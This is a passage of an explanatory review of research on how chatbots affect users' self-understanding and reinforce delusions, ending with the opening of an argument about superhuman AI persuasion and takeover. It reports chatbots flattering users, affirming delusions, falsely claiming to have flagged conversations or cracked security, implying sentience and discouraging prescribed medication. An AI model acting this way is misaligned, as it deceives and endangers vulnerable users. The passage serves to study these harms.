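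Each harm needs a different test. Researchers could look for a false self-image by comparing Anna's description of herself with her friends' descriptions. To find out whether she adopted her picture of herself from the chatbot, they would need to know how she formed it. To detect a weakened ability to understand herself, they would have to test how well she does this without the chatbot.

Researchers don't yet share a definition of the self that would let them combine their results. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction published between 2013 and July 2025, found six ways of framing the self. The review sorts the risks into four areas: agency and autonomy, identity and authorship, the capacity for relationships, and the making of meaning. It covers systems from simple scripted chatbots to language models. It lists the risks researchers discuss but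 doesn't estimate how often they occur.

### A partner who might be abusive

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that her partner, Dan, reads her messages and sulks when she sees her friends, and asks whether he is abusive. The chatbot says that he is, and that she has been playing down his behaviour to avoid conflict. She accepts this, which changes her view of herself as well as of Dan. She used to think she stayed at home because she was shy, and now she thinks she was afraid.

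The chatbot doesn't have the facts needed to tell whether this picture is false. The label may be wrong if Dan read her messages once, after discovering an affair. But if he reads them every night and has also threatened her, which she was too ashamed to mention, the label is right and the answer may even be too mild.

Anna could also be right about Dan and still have adopted the view from the chatbot. One way to tell is to ask whether she can say which incidents matter, why they matter to her, and what would change her mind. If she can say only that the chatbot called him abusive, Dan may be able to talk her out of that view as quickly as she adopted it. The third harm would show up later, if she could no longer tell whether a new partner frightened her without asking the chatbot.

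*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In one group, Claude called users' partners "abusive", "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users asked questions such as "does he love me", accepted the answers, and in some cases ended relationships because of them. The transcripts can't show which partners were abusive, but Sharma and colleagues see a risk even where Claude was right, because it did not help users work out for themselves what treatment they would accept.

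Asking users for their own view instead of answering also has risks. If an abusive partner has spent years teaching someone to distrust her own judgement, asking her what she thinks could leave her no better off. Some of the most vulnerable users in the same data described ongoing domestic violence. Sharma and colleagues accept that in a crisis, immediate safety should come before helping people reach their own judgement.

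In a better answer, the AI would tell Anna plainly that monitoring her messages and discouraging her from seeing friends can be signs of abuse. It would also ask about threats and violence, acknowledge that it has only her account, and tell her where to find help. Anna would then have information she might urgently need, and she could still decide for herself what the relationship had been.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

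The best experiments on self-understanding concern a less serious version of Anna's problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who wrote "I think I did something wrong".

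The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

One study tested AI models on 2,000 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often.

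These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority for two of the three sets of prompts. For a typical model, the rate for ordinary requests is based on only 885 of 3,027 replies. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted the excluded replies in different ways. In an earlier version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

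Three experiments then measured how such replies affect people. Participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a seven-point scale, between participants who got a sycophantic reply and those who got a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
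|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. The tone of the reply did not significantly affect either rating, and neither did telling participants that an AI had written it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same with their political chatbot.

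In the third experiment, which was closer to real life, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, but participants were judging their own conduct, which they already knew a lot about.

According to the earlier version of the paper, one chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the 1.03-point gap could come from flattery, from condemnation or from both. If the two contributed equally, flattery would account for about half a point.

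It is also unclear who was right in the real disputes. The imagined disputes came with a community verdict, and the sycophantic reply moved people away from it. No outsider had judged the real ones, and some participants who felt more justified may have had good reason to. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can quickly change how people judge their own behaviour, but not that the new judgement was false. The researchers did not follow up to see whether people apologised.

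One likely reason for the effect is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. Users didn't seem to notice, and called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Parshall, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, quotes the ethicist Cody Turner, who thinks flattery from a computer may be especially harmful because people subconsciously regard computers as more objective than humans. The second experiment gives this some support, since sycophancy had stronger effects on people who thought the adviser was objective, whether they believed it was a person or an AI.

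### Handing over the interpretation of one's life

The experiments exposed people who had agreed to take part to flattery, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked at what users bring to a chatbot on their own. They define someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. The first two conditions roughly match a false picture and one adopted from someone else.

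Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude the loss of a skill from their definition unless a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, for example, is no less able to live by her values. The ability to interpret one's own feelings seems to qualify, but their method couldn't measure its loss because they saw each conversation separately.

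A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They took conversations from one week in December 2025 and used a small model to filter out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

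| Type of distortion | Example of the severe level | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the model as a matter of course | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

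These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The risk was higher in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

When the model distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and seldom by inventing facts. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, though users' own identity and abilities were also common subjects. When the model made a value judgment, users had nearly always asked for it, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely disputed it.

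The regrets mostly concerned messages that Claude had drafted and users had sent to a partner or relative. Users later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI to communicate, found a similar unease. One participant felt like a poor communicator who sounded like a good one with AI, and asked "is that really me?" Another sometimes felt that their partner was dating the AI. These people could still tell that the words weren't theirs, so accounts like these would miss anyone who had lost that ability.

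The percentages are less precise than they look. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that allows "moderate" to become "severe". Rare events make such errors matter more. If the process wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000, or 0.05%, the false alarms would make up

0.05 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 66%

of all the conversations it rated as severe for distorted beliefs. On the other hand, the method misses anyone who never returns to tell Claude that its advice went badly, or who never realises it. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating the rates as definitive. The study also covers only Claude, and two of its four authors worked for Anthropic.

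In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the researchers found that the share with moderate or severe potential grew, especially from about June 2025. It grew within high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

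### Why training on approval produces flattery

During post-training, developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, or collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers use this feedback to train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If people like agreement, the preference model learns to reward agreement along with accuracy and clear writing.

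Even a slight preference can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose half of a chatbot's possible replies to Anna take her side, and the preference model always scores those a little higher. If it picks the best of eight drafts, the chance that at least one of them takes her side is

1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%

so she will almost always hear that she was right. Real preference models also reward many other qualities, which weakens this effect.

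People seem to prefer flattery. In the earlier report by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

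Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not false beliefs users hold about themselves, since users think those beliefs are true.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call the general problem "alignment myopia". A rating given seconds after reading a reply can reflect the comfort it gives, but not its effects on someone over a year, which might include a loss of self-reflection. Denton and colleagues don't want developers to replace users' preferences with a fixed idea of what is good for them, which would be paternalistic.

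One test suggests that approval is only part of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the preference model strongly favoured harmful replies, it should have picked them more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly rose or fell. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect of approval but did not eliminate the harmful replies.

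### "You are someone who cares"

A chatbot could also change Anna's view of herself to persuade her of something else. It might tell her that she is clearly someone who cares about people, then ask her to sign a petition. Refusing would then feel like rejecting a pleasant description of herself. If she signs, she has some evidence that the description is true, and she may still believe it after she has forgotten the petition. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this would be a process harm if the chatbot had no basis for the description.

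There is little direct evidence on how much a chatbot can change people's view of themselves by labeling them. It plausibly can, because other kinds of feedback from AI have had this effect. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song et al., 2026) cites studies in which positive feedback from AI improved people's view of themselves and criticism made it worse.

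A chatbot that remembers its users could choose a label to suit each one. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a companion chatbot called Day worked from written profiles of its users. One profile described a person whose wish to be good, caring and responsible "sometimes leads to self-sacrifice", and who needed a companion to challenge this gently. The profile was meant to make Day a better companion, but a fundraiser could use the same description to work out how to pressure that person into giving.

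Two findings suggest that the danger has limits. In the political experiments, information collected about people beforehand added very little to persuasion. People may also reject a description that doesn't fit. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI that helps people reword negative thoughts, cites evidence that statements users don't identify with can seem eerie and threaten their sense of autonomy. It also draws on self-verification theory, which holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. A label probably works best when it exaggerates something Anna already believes about herself. A chatbot could more easily persuade a generous person that she is selfless than a selfish person that she is generous.

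### Drifting towards the chatbot's traits

People may also come to see themselves as more like the chatbot even when it says nothing about their character. Li and colleagues tested this with 92 Americans, who rated themselves on 20 personality traits and then chatted with GPT-4o. Half were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, such as what they would do if money and time were no object, and half to discuss impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Participants rated themselves again after the chats, which lasted nine minutes on average.

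To measure the chatbot's "personality", the researchers had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the answers. This doesn't require GPT-4o to have a real character, only a consistent manner that people can pick up, and participants' impressions of it did match its self-ratings closely. The researchers then added up the gaps between each person and the chatbot:

distance = |gap on trait 1| + |gap on trait 2| + … + |gap on trait 20|

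With each trait scored from 0 to 1, the average distance in the personal group fell from 4.188 to 3.832. Spread over 20 traits, this is

(4.188 − 3.832) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points per trait on a 100-point slider. In the impersonal group the fall was 0.8 points per trait, which was not statistically significant. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

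The shift is small even compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers. Across both groups, ratings moved up or down by an average of 7.8 points per trait, so most of the movement did not bring people closer to the chatbot.

The experiment also had no group that rated themselves twice without a chat. Li and colleagues argue that the weaker result for impersonal topics rules out an effect of repeated questioning. It does make that less likely, but talking about one's hopes might make anyone feel better about themselves, whoever was listening. Twelve of the 20 traits were positive, and if GPT-4o scored itself high on those, a rise in self-esteem would look like a move towards the chatbot. A stronger test, which Li and colleagues suggest for future work, would be to give different groups chatbots with different personalities and check whether each group moved towards its own chatbot.

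The study also found that people in the personal group became more like each other. The average distance between two participants fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 5%. The statistical test treats the 1,035 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 46 people, each of whom appears in 45 pairs, so the result is less certain than its very low p-value suggests.

Earlier research found that two people's self-descriptions also converge after a single conversation, so this kind of drift is not unique to AI. Li and colleagues worry more about scale. A person's friends differ from one another and influence her in different ways, while millions of people talk to the same few models. They also warn that someone could make users more anxious or submissive by designing a chatbot to seem that way. The same effect might help people, for example if a chatbot displayed positive traits that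 a user already had but undervalued.

All this depends on whether the drift lasts and accumulates, which the experiment didn't test. Denton and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that "sustained engagement" with AI can change how people see themselves, but each participant had only one short conversation.

### Real insight and the missing long-term studies

Friends, parents, therapists and novels have always shaped how people understand themselves, so an idea about oneself isn't harmful just because it came from outside. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) compares talking to a chatbot with keeping a diary, in which a person's story takes shape as she writes it down. A chatbot can also ask questions and offer interpretations, as another person could. Someone who is lonely, or too ashamed to tell a friend, might get help with her story that she would otherwise lack.

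A chatbot has only what Anna types to go on, while her oldest friend knew her before she met Dan, has seen the two of them together, and can tell her that she was just as jealous with her last boyfriend. But a human friend can also be biased, possessive or a flatterer, and the critical chatbot in Cheng's experiment may have given tougher advice than many friends would.

Some people say that chatbots have helped them understand themselves or others. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy*, one participant said that AI could "help you see things more clearly" and described a process of "self-reconciliation". Another had learned new ways to communicate from AI and could now handle similar situations without it. *Rewriting the Self* distinguishes helpful reframing from sycophancy. If someone called herself a failure, a sycophantic chatbot would agree, while a helpful one would suggest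 a kinder view that still fitted her values and seemed attainable.

A false insight can feel as illuminating as a true one, so it is hard to know how much of this insight is real. The people who received flattering advice, for example, thought it was better advice. But nobody checks the insights people get from friends or novels against an objective record either, so it would be unfair to dismiss only those from a chatbot.

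The evidence for the three harms is very uneven. For a false picture of oneself, good short experiments show that flattery changes how people judge their own conduct, but only the imagined disputes had an outside verdict to compare those judgements with. For a picture of oneself adopted from a chatbot, transcripts show users accepting its verdicts, but not what they believed a month later. There is almost no evidence for a weakened ability to interpret one's own feelings. Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that "people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations", but her experiments were not designed to test this.

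Denton and colleagues argue that people who keep replacing introspection with AI guidance may gradually lose trust in their own intuition. The longer studies they cite are only indirect evidence for this. One followed cancer specialists for a year and found that their expertise gradually eroded as they used AI, but the ability to read one's own feelings may not decline the way a professional skill does. Another found that adolescents who confided only in chatbots had a weaker sense of meaning, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already felt that way. A third found that people readily followed personal advice from AI and their well-being did not improve, but well-being is different from self-understanding.

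A direct test would randomly assign people to use or not use a chatbot for personal matters for perhaps a year. Researchers would compare how participants describe themselves with how people who know them well describe them, and at the end ask participants to make sense of a new conflict without help. The study would be expensive, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it finished.

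## Delusions reinforced in long conversations with chatbots

Some people have become convinced, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that they had transformed mathematics or found a conscious machine. Psychiatrists have identified a few dozen patients whose delusions seem to have got worse through chatbot use, but can rarely tell whether a chatbot caused the delusion.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Most of the conspiracy beliefs in the debunking experiments were not delusions by this definition, because they weakened after a few minutes of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader state in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations, disorganised thinking and difficulty with daily life.

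"AI psychosis", or "chatbot psychosis", is a popular label for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse during intensive use of a chatbot. It isn't a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes three common themes in the reported cases: users believe that they are having a spiritual awakening or have a spiritual mission, that the chatbot is conscious or even divine, or that it returns their romantic love.

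The idea that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis goes back to a 2023 editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, summarises his reasoning: the conversation feels real, but few people understand the technology behind it, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. News reports made the label "AI psychosis" popular in 2025. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

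### Two cases

Allan Brooks, a Canadian father of three, had no history of mental illness. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts how, in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him over three weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied "Not even remotely crazy" and praised him for asking questions that "stretch the edges of human understanding", according to Futurism. It then falsely claimed to have proved the theory by breaking through digital security. Brooks concluded that the world's computer systems were in danger and began warning everyone he could find.

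Another chatbot, Gemini, helped Brooks break free of the delusion. Fortune (2025) reports that the experience left him worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks, falsely, that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI.

Doctors documented a second case in more detail in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his thirties, also with no psychiatric history, took large amounts of magic mushrooms and ketamine, along with cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He slept about five hours over the next six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

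He began by asking how mushrooms could "unleash" his potential. Later he wrote that he had "cracked the code" of life, and asked whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT told him "you might actually be at the frontier of human consciousness right now". When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it said he had "a billion-pound brain" and suggested ways to promote his revelations. It also gave him some sensible advice, such as getting sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But after he went to hospital, it played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

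The doctors detained him under mental health law, and he later agreed to take olanzapine for a time. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He recovered over several weeks. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken before his detention a more likely cause than the chatbot, though the patient believes the chatbot amplified his condition. He later put the same prompt into a different model, and the reply included a suggestion to speak to a doctor.

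### How the loop works

In both cases the belief grew through a loop:

1. The user proposes an idea, often as a question. Brooks asked whether he was delusional, and the man in hospital asked about a parallel universe.
2. The model affirms the idea and adds to it. Models tend to do this partly because developers train them on users' approval.
3. The addition stays in the conversation. A model writes each reply from the earlier messages as well as the newest one, so a theory with a name and a supposed proof becomes part of the material for every later answer. Some chatbots also carry details from one conversation to the next.
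4. The user consults other people less, and so meets fewer objections. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote that he "started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors".

The user then returns with a bolder idea. A new chatbot may help because it hasn't taken part in the earlier exchanges, but in these two cases the second chatbot also ran on a different model, which could explain the better answers.

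The best record of this reinforcement comes from Moore and colleagues, who collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. A typical reply restated what the user had said, extended it, and told the user how important it was.

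Affection seems to strengthen the loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. But long, absorbing conversations may lead to romance as well as result from it. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show whether those users' chatbots flattered them any less.

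### Could a perfectly rational person fall into it?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to find out whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that vaccines are safe or dangerous, and that they are in fact safe. She talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round:

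1. Anna voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her confidence in it.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion Anna has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. Anna updates her confidence correctly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

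Each report of danger multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, the odds are 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something false.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot almost never produced that degree of false certainty, while one that was sycophantic in every reply produced it in half of its conversations. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

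Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the danger without removing it, and the model's own numbers show why. If Anna says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot can support her unless both facts point towards safety, so she hears a fact suggesting danger with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she says that vaccines are safe, she hears one only when both facts point towards danger, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If p is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next fact will increase it is

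0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This is more than one half when p is above about 0.71, and the conversation then tends to make her surer of the falsehood. At lower values of p, it tends to lead her back to the truth. If she starts from even odds, three facts in a row that suggest danger are enough to take her past 0.71.

Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much safer, but still at some extra risk when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they could detect it more easily. Real users don't always act on such suspicions. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks suspected ChatGPT of sycophancy but kept spiralling. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

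In the model, Anna has no friends or newspapers to consult, so it probably exaggerates the risk for someone with an ordinary social life. It also doesn't explain why a person with a delusion keeps believing it after enough contrary evidence to change an ideal reasoner's mind, only how a person might become certain of a falsehood.

### How chatbots respond to delusional messages

The simplest tests use one message at a time. Elaine Shen of Columbia University and her co-authors sent 79 statements suggestive of psychosis, and 79 similar but ordinary ones, to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies. Gratzer, in *From the Editor*, quotes one statement in which the user claims that a "cosmic council" has appointed them to guide humanity and asks what to do first. ChatGPT called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and listed priorities.

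With GPT-5 Auto, the newest version tested, the odds of a worse rating were 8.5 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the ordinary ones. For the free version, Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43, while a passage Gratzer quotes from the study gives about 26. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change they describe. If 5% of replies to ordinary statements were poor, odds 8.5 times as high would mean that about 31% of replies to psychotic statements were poor.

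*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 models respond as a conversation develops, which a single message can't show. Each model received the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month. The fictional user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moved gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas involving the AI itself. Four trained psychology students judged when each model first treated the messages as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when each model first advised the user to use chatbots less or stop using them.

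| Model | First treated as a possible mental health problem | First advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never |

Models that recognised the problem did not always interrupt the loop. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually treated the user's state as a clinical problem, but they kept offering their own support and never suggested a break. A model can also respond too early. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour as premature medicalisation, because a tired person who reports something odd on the third day may be perfectly well.

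The researchers had only one conversation with each model and followed the same script whatever it replied, so the test can't show whether a better answer would have helped a real person. They ran it in November and December 2025, so it is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Some newer models seem to do better. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

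Models may handle subtle delusions worse than obvious ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test in which models reinforced delusions more readily when the simulated user only hinted at them. Tracking such hints may help models respond better. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language escalated much less when the AI adjusted its replies to a running score of how delusional the user seemed.

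### How common it is

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, with a psychotic disorder whose symptoms had apparently worsened through chatbot use. Researchers in Denmark did a similar search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, and PsyPost adds that 11 of the 38, or about 0.02% of all the patients, had worsened delusions.

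These figures are probably too low, because a case appears in the records only if somebody mentioned the chatbot to a doctor and the doctor wrote it down. Østergaard, who led the Danish research, says the known cases are a small part of the total.

OpenAI's figure is much larger in absolute terms. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people a week. The estimate comes from an automated analysis and counts people who show signs of illness for any reason. Some would have been ill without ChatGPT, but nobody has published the comparison with similar non-users that would show how many.

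Bergson and colleagues report that a chatbot seemed to worsen psychosis in 0.013% of patients over more than three years. They say this figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI estimated something different, the share of users who showed signs of illness in a single week.

### Cause, amplifier or theme

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen a delusion that already exists or is starting to form, or feature in a delusion that would have been just as severe without it.

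Delusions have long involved technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. At Vanderbilt, another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. The group whose symptoms chatbot use had apparently worsened was the same size, so a delusion about AI is not in itself evidence that AI caused harm.

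The best-supported view is that chatbots worsen existing symptoms. Bergson and colleagues classed 18 of their 28 AI psychosis cases this way, and only 3 as cases in which the chatbot set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. In another 6, the AI had become the focus of the delusion. Most of the 28 people had received psychiatric treatment before, though not necessarily for psychosis. In the chat logs, chatbots affirmed ideas that a friend or doctor would have questioned, which is a plausible way for the harm to happen.

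It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a delusion. Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI harmlessly. This difference would appear if chatbots can trigger psychosis, but also if people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots to make sense of strange new experiences. The records aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

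Individual cases have the same problem. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media before he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over the three months before her hospital visit. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also arrived with a fever and had not been sleeping at all.

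Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. This timing suggests that the model may have contributed, but the period after the release covers more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

Causing a delusion and worsening one may also be hard to separate in principle. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Someone with a slight tendency towards psychosis might have stayed well for life without the chatbot, and a healthier person might have had the same conversations unharmed. To test this, researchers would need to follow people over time, with dated chat logs and regular checks of their symptoms.

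### A harm that nobody intends

In these cases, the belief usually started with the user. The chatbots had no position to promote, whereas a campaign's chatbot is meant to bring Anna to a particular view. The chatbot simulated by Chandra and colleagues only validates each message, and the user becomes certain through repeated validation. They stress that it isn't trying to convince anyone of anything.

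Researchers can easily miss this harm if they use the usual measure of persuasion, which compares the average views of two groups. In the simulation with constant sycophancy, half of the users became certain of the truth and half became certain of the falsehood. Their average confidence in the truth stayed at 50%, so the measured effect would be zero even though every user had ended up at an extreme.

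Delusions harm people's beliefs and often their self-understanding. A man who thinks he has a billion-pound brain is mistaken about himself, and may leave his job or refuse treatment because of it. The damage can outlast the delusion, as it did for Brooks, who no longer knew how far he could trust his own mind. Sharma analyzed conversations with Claude and found milder versions of the same pattern.

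### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits, including one by Brooks, were already under way.

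The eight states are suing under consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Such cases can depend on whether a company misled customers about a product's safety, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT can cause psychosis.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep developing safeguards with experts. It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take a break, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Most of the protections it named are for young people, but Brooks and most of the patients at Vanderbilt were adults.

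## The argument that superhuman persuasion would be catastrophic

The chatbots that reinforced people's delusions had no aim of their own. A system that had one, and could influence people better than any human can, might do far more damage. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, makes this case for Forethought in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. AI's ability to influence people is well within the human range today.
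2. It can go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over society and humans can't get it back.
4. Persuasion at or above the level of the best humans could be catastrophic even without a takeover. It could spread false beliefs while people are deciding how to handle superhuman AI, or fix preferences that better reflection would not have produced.

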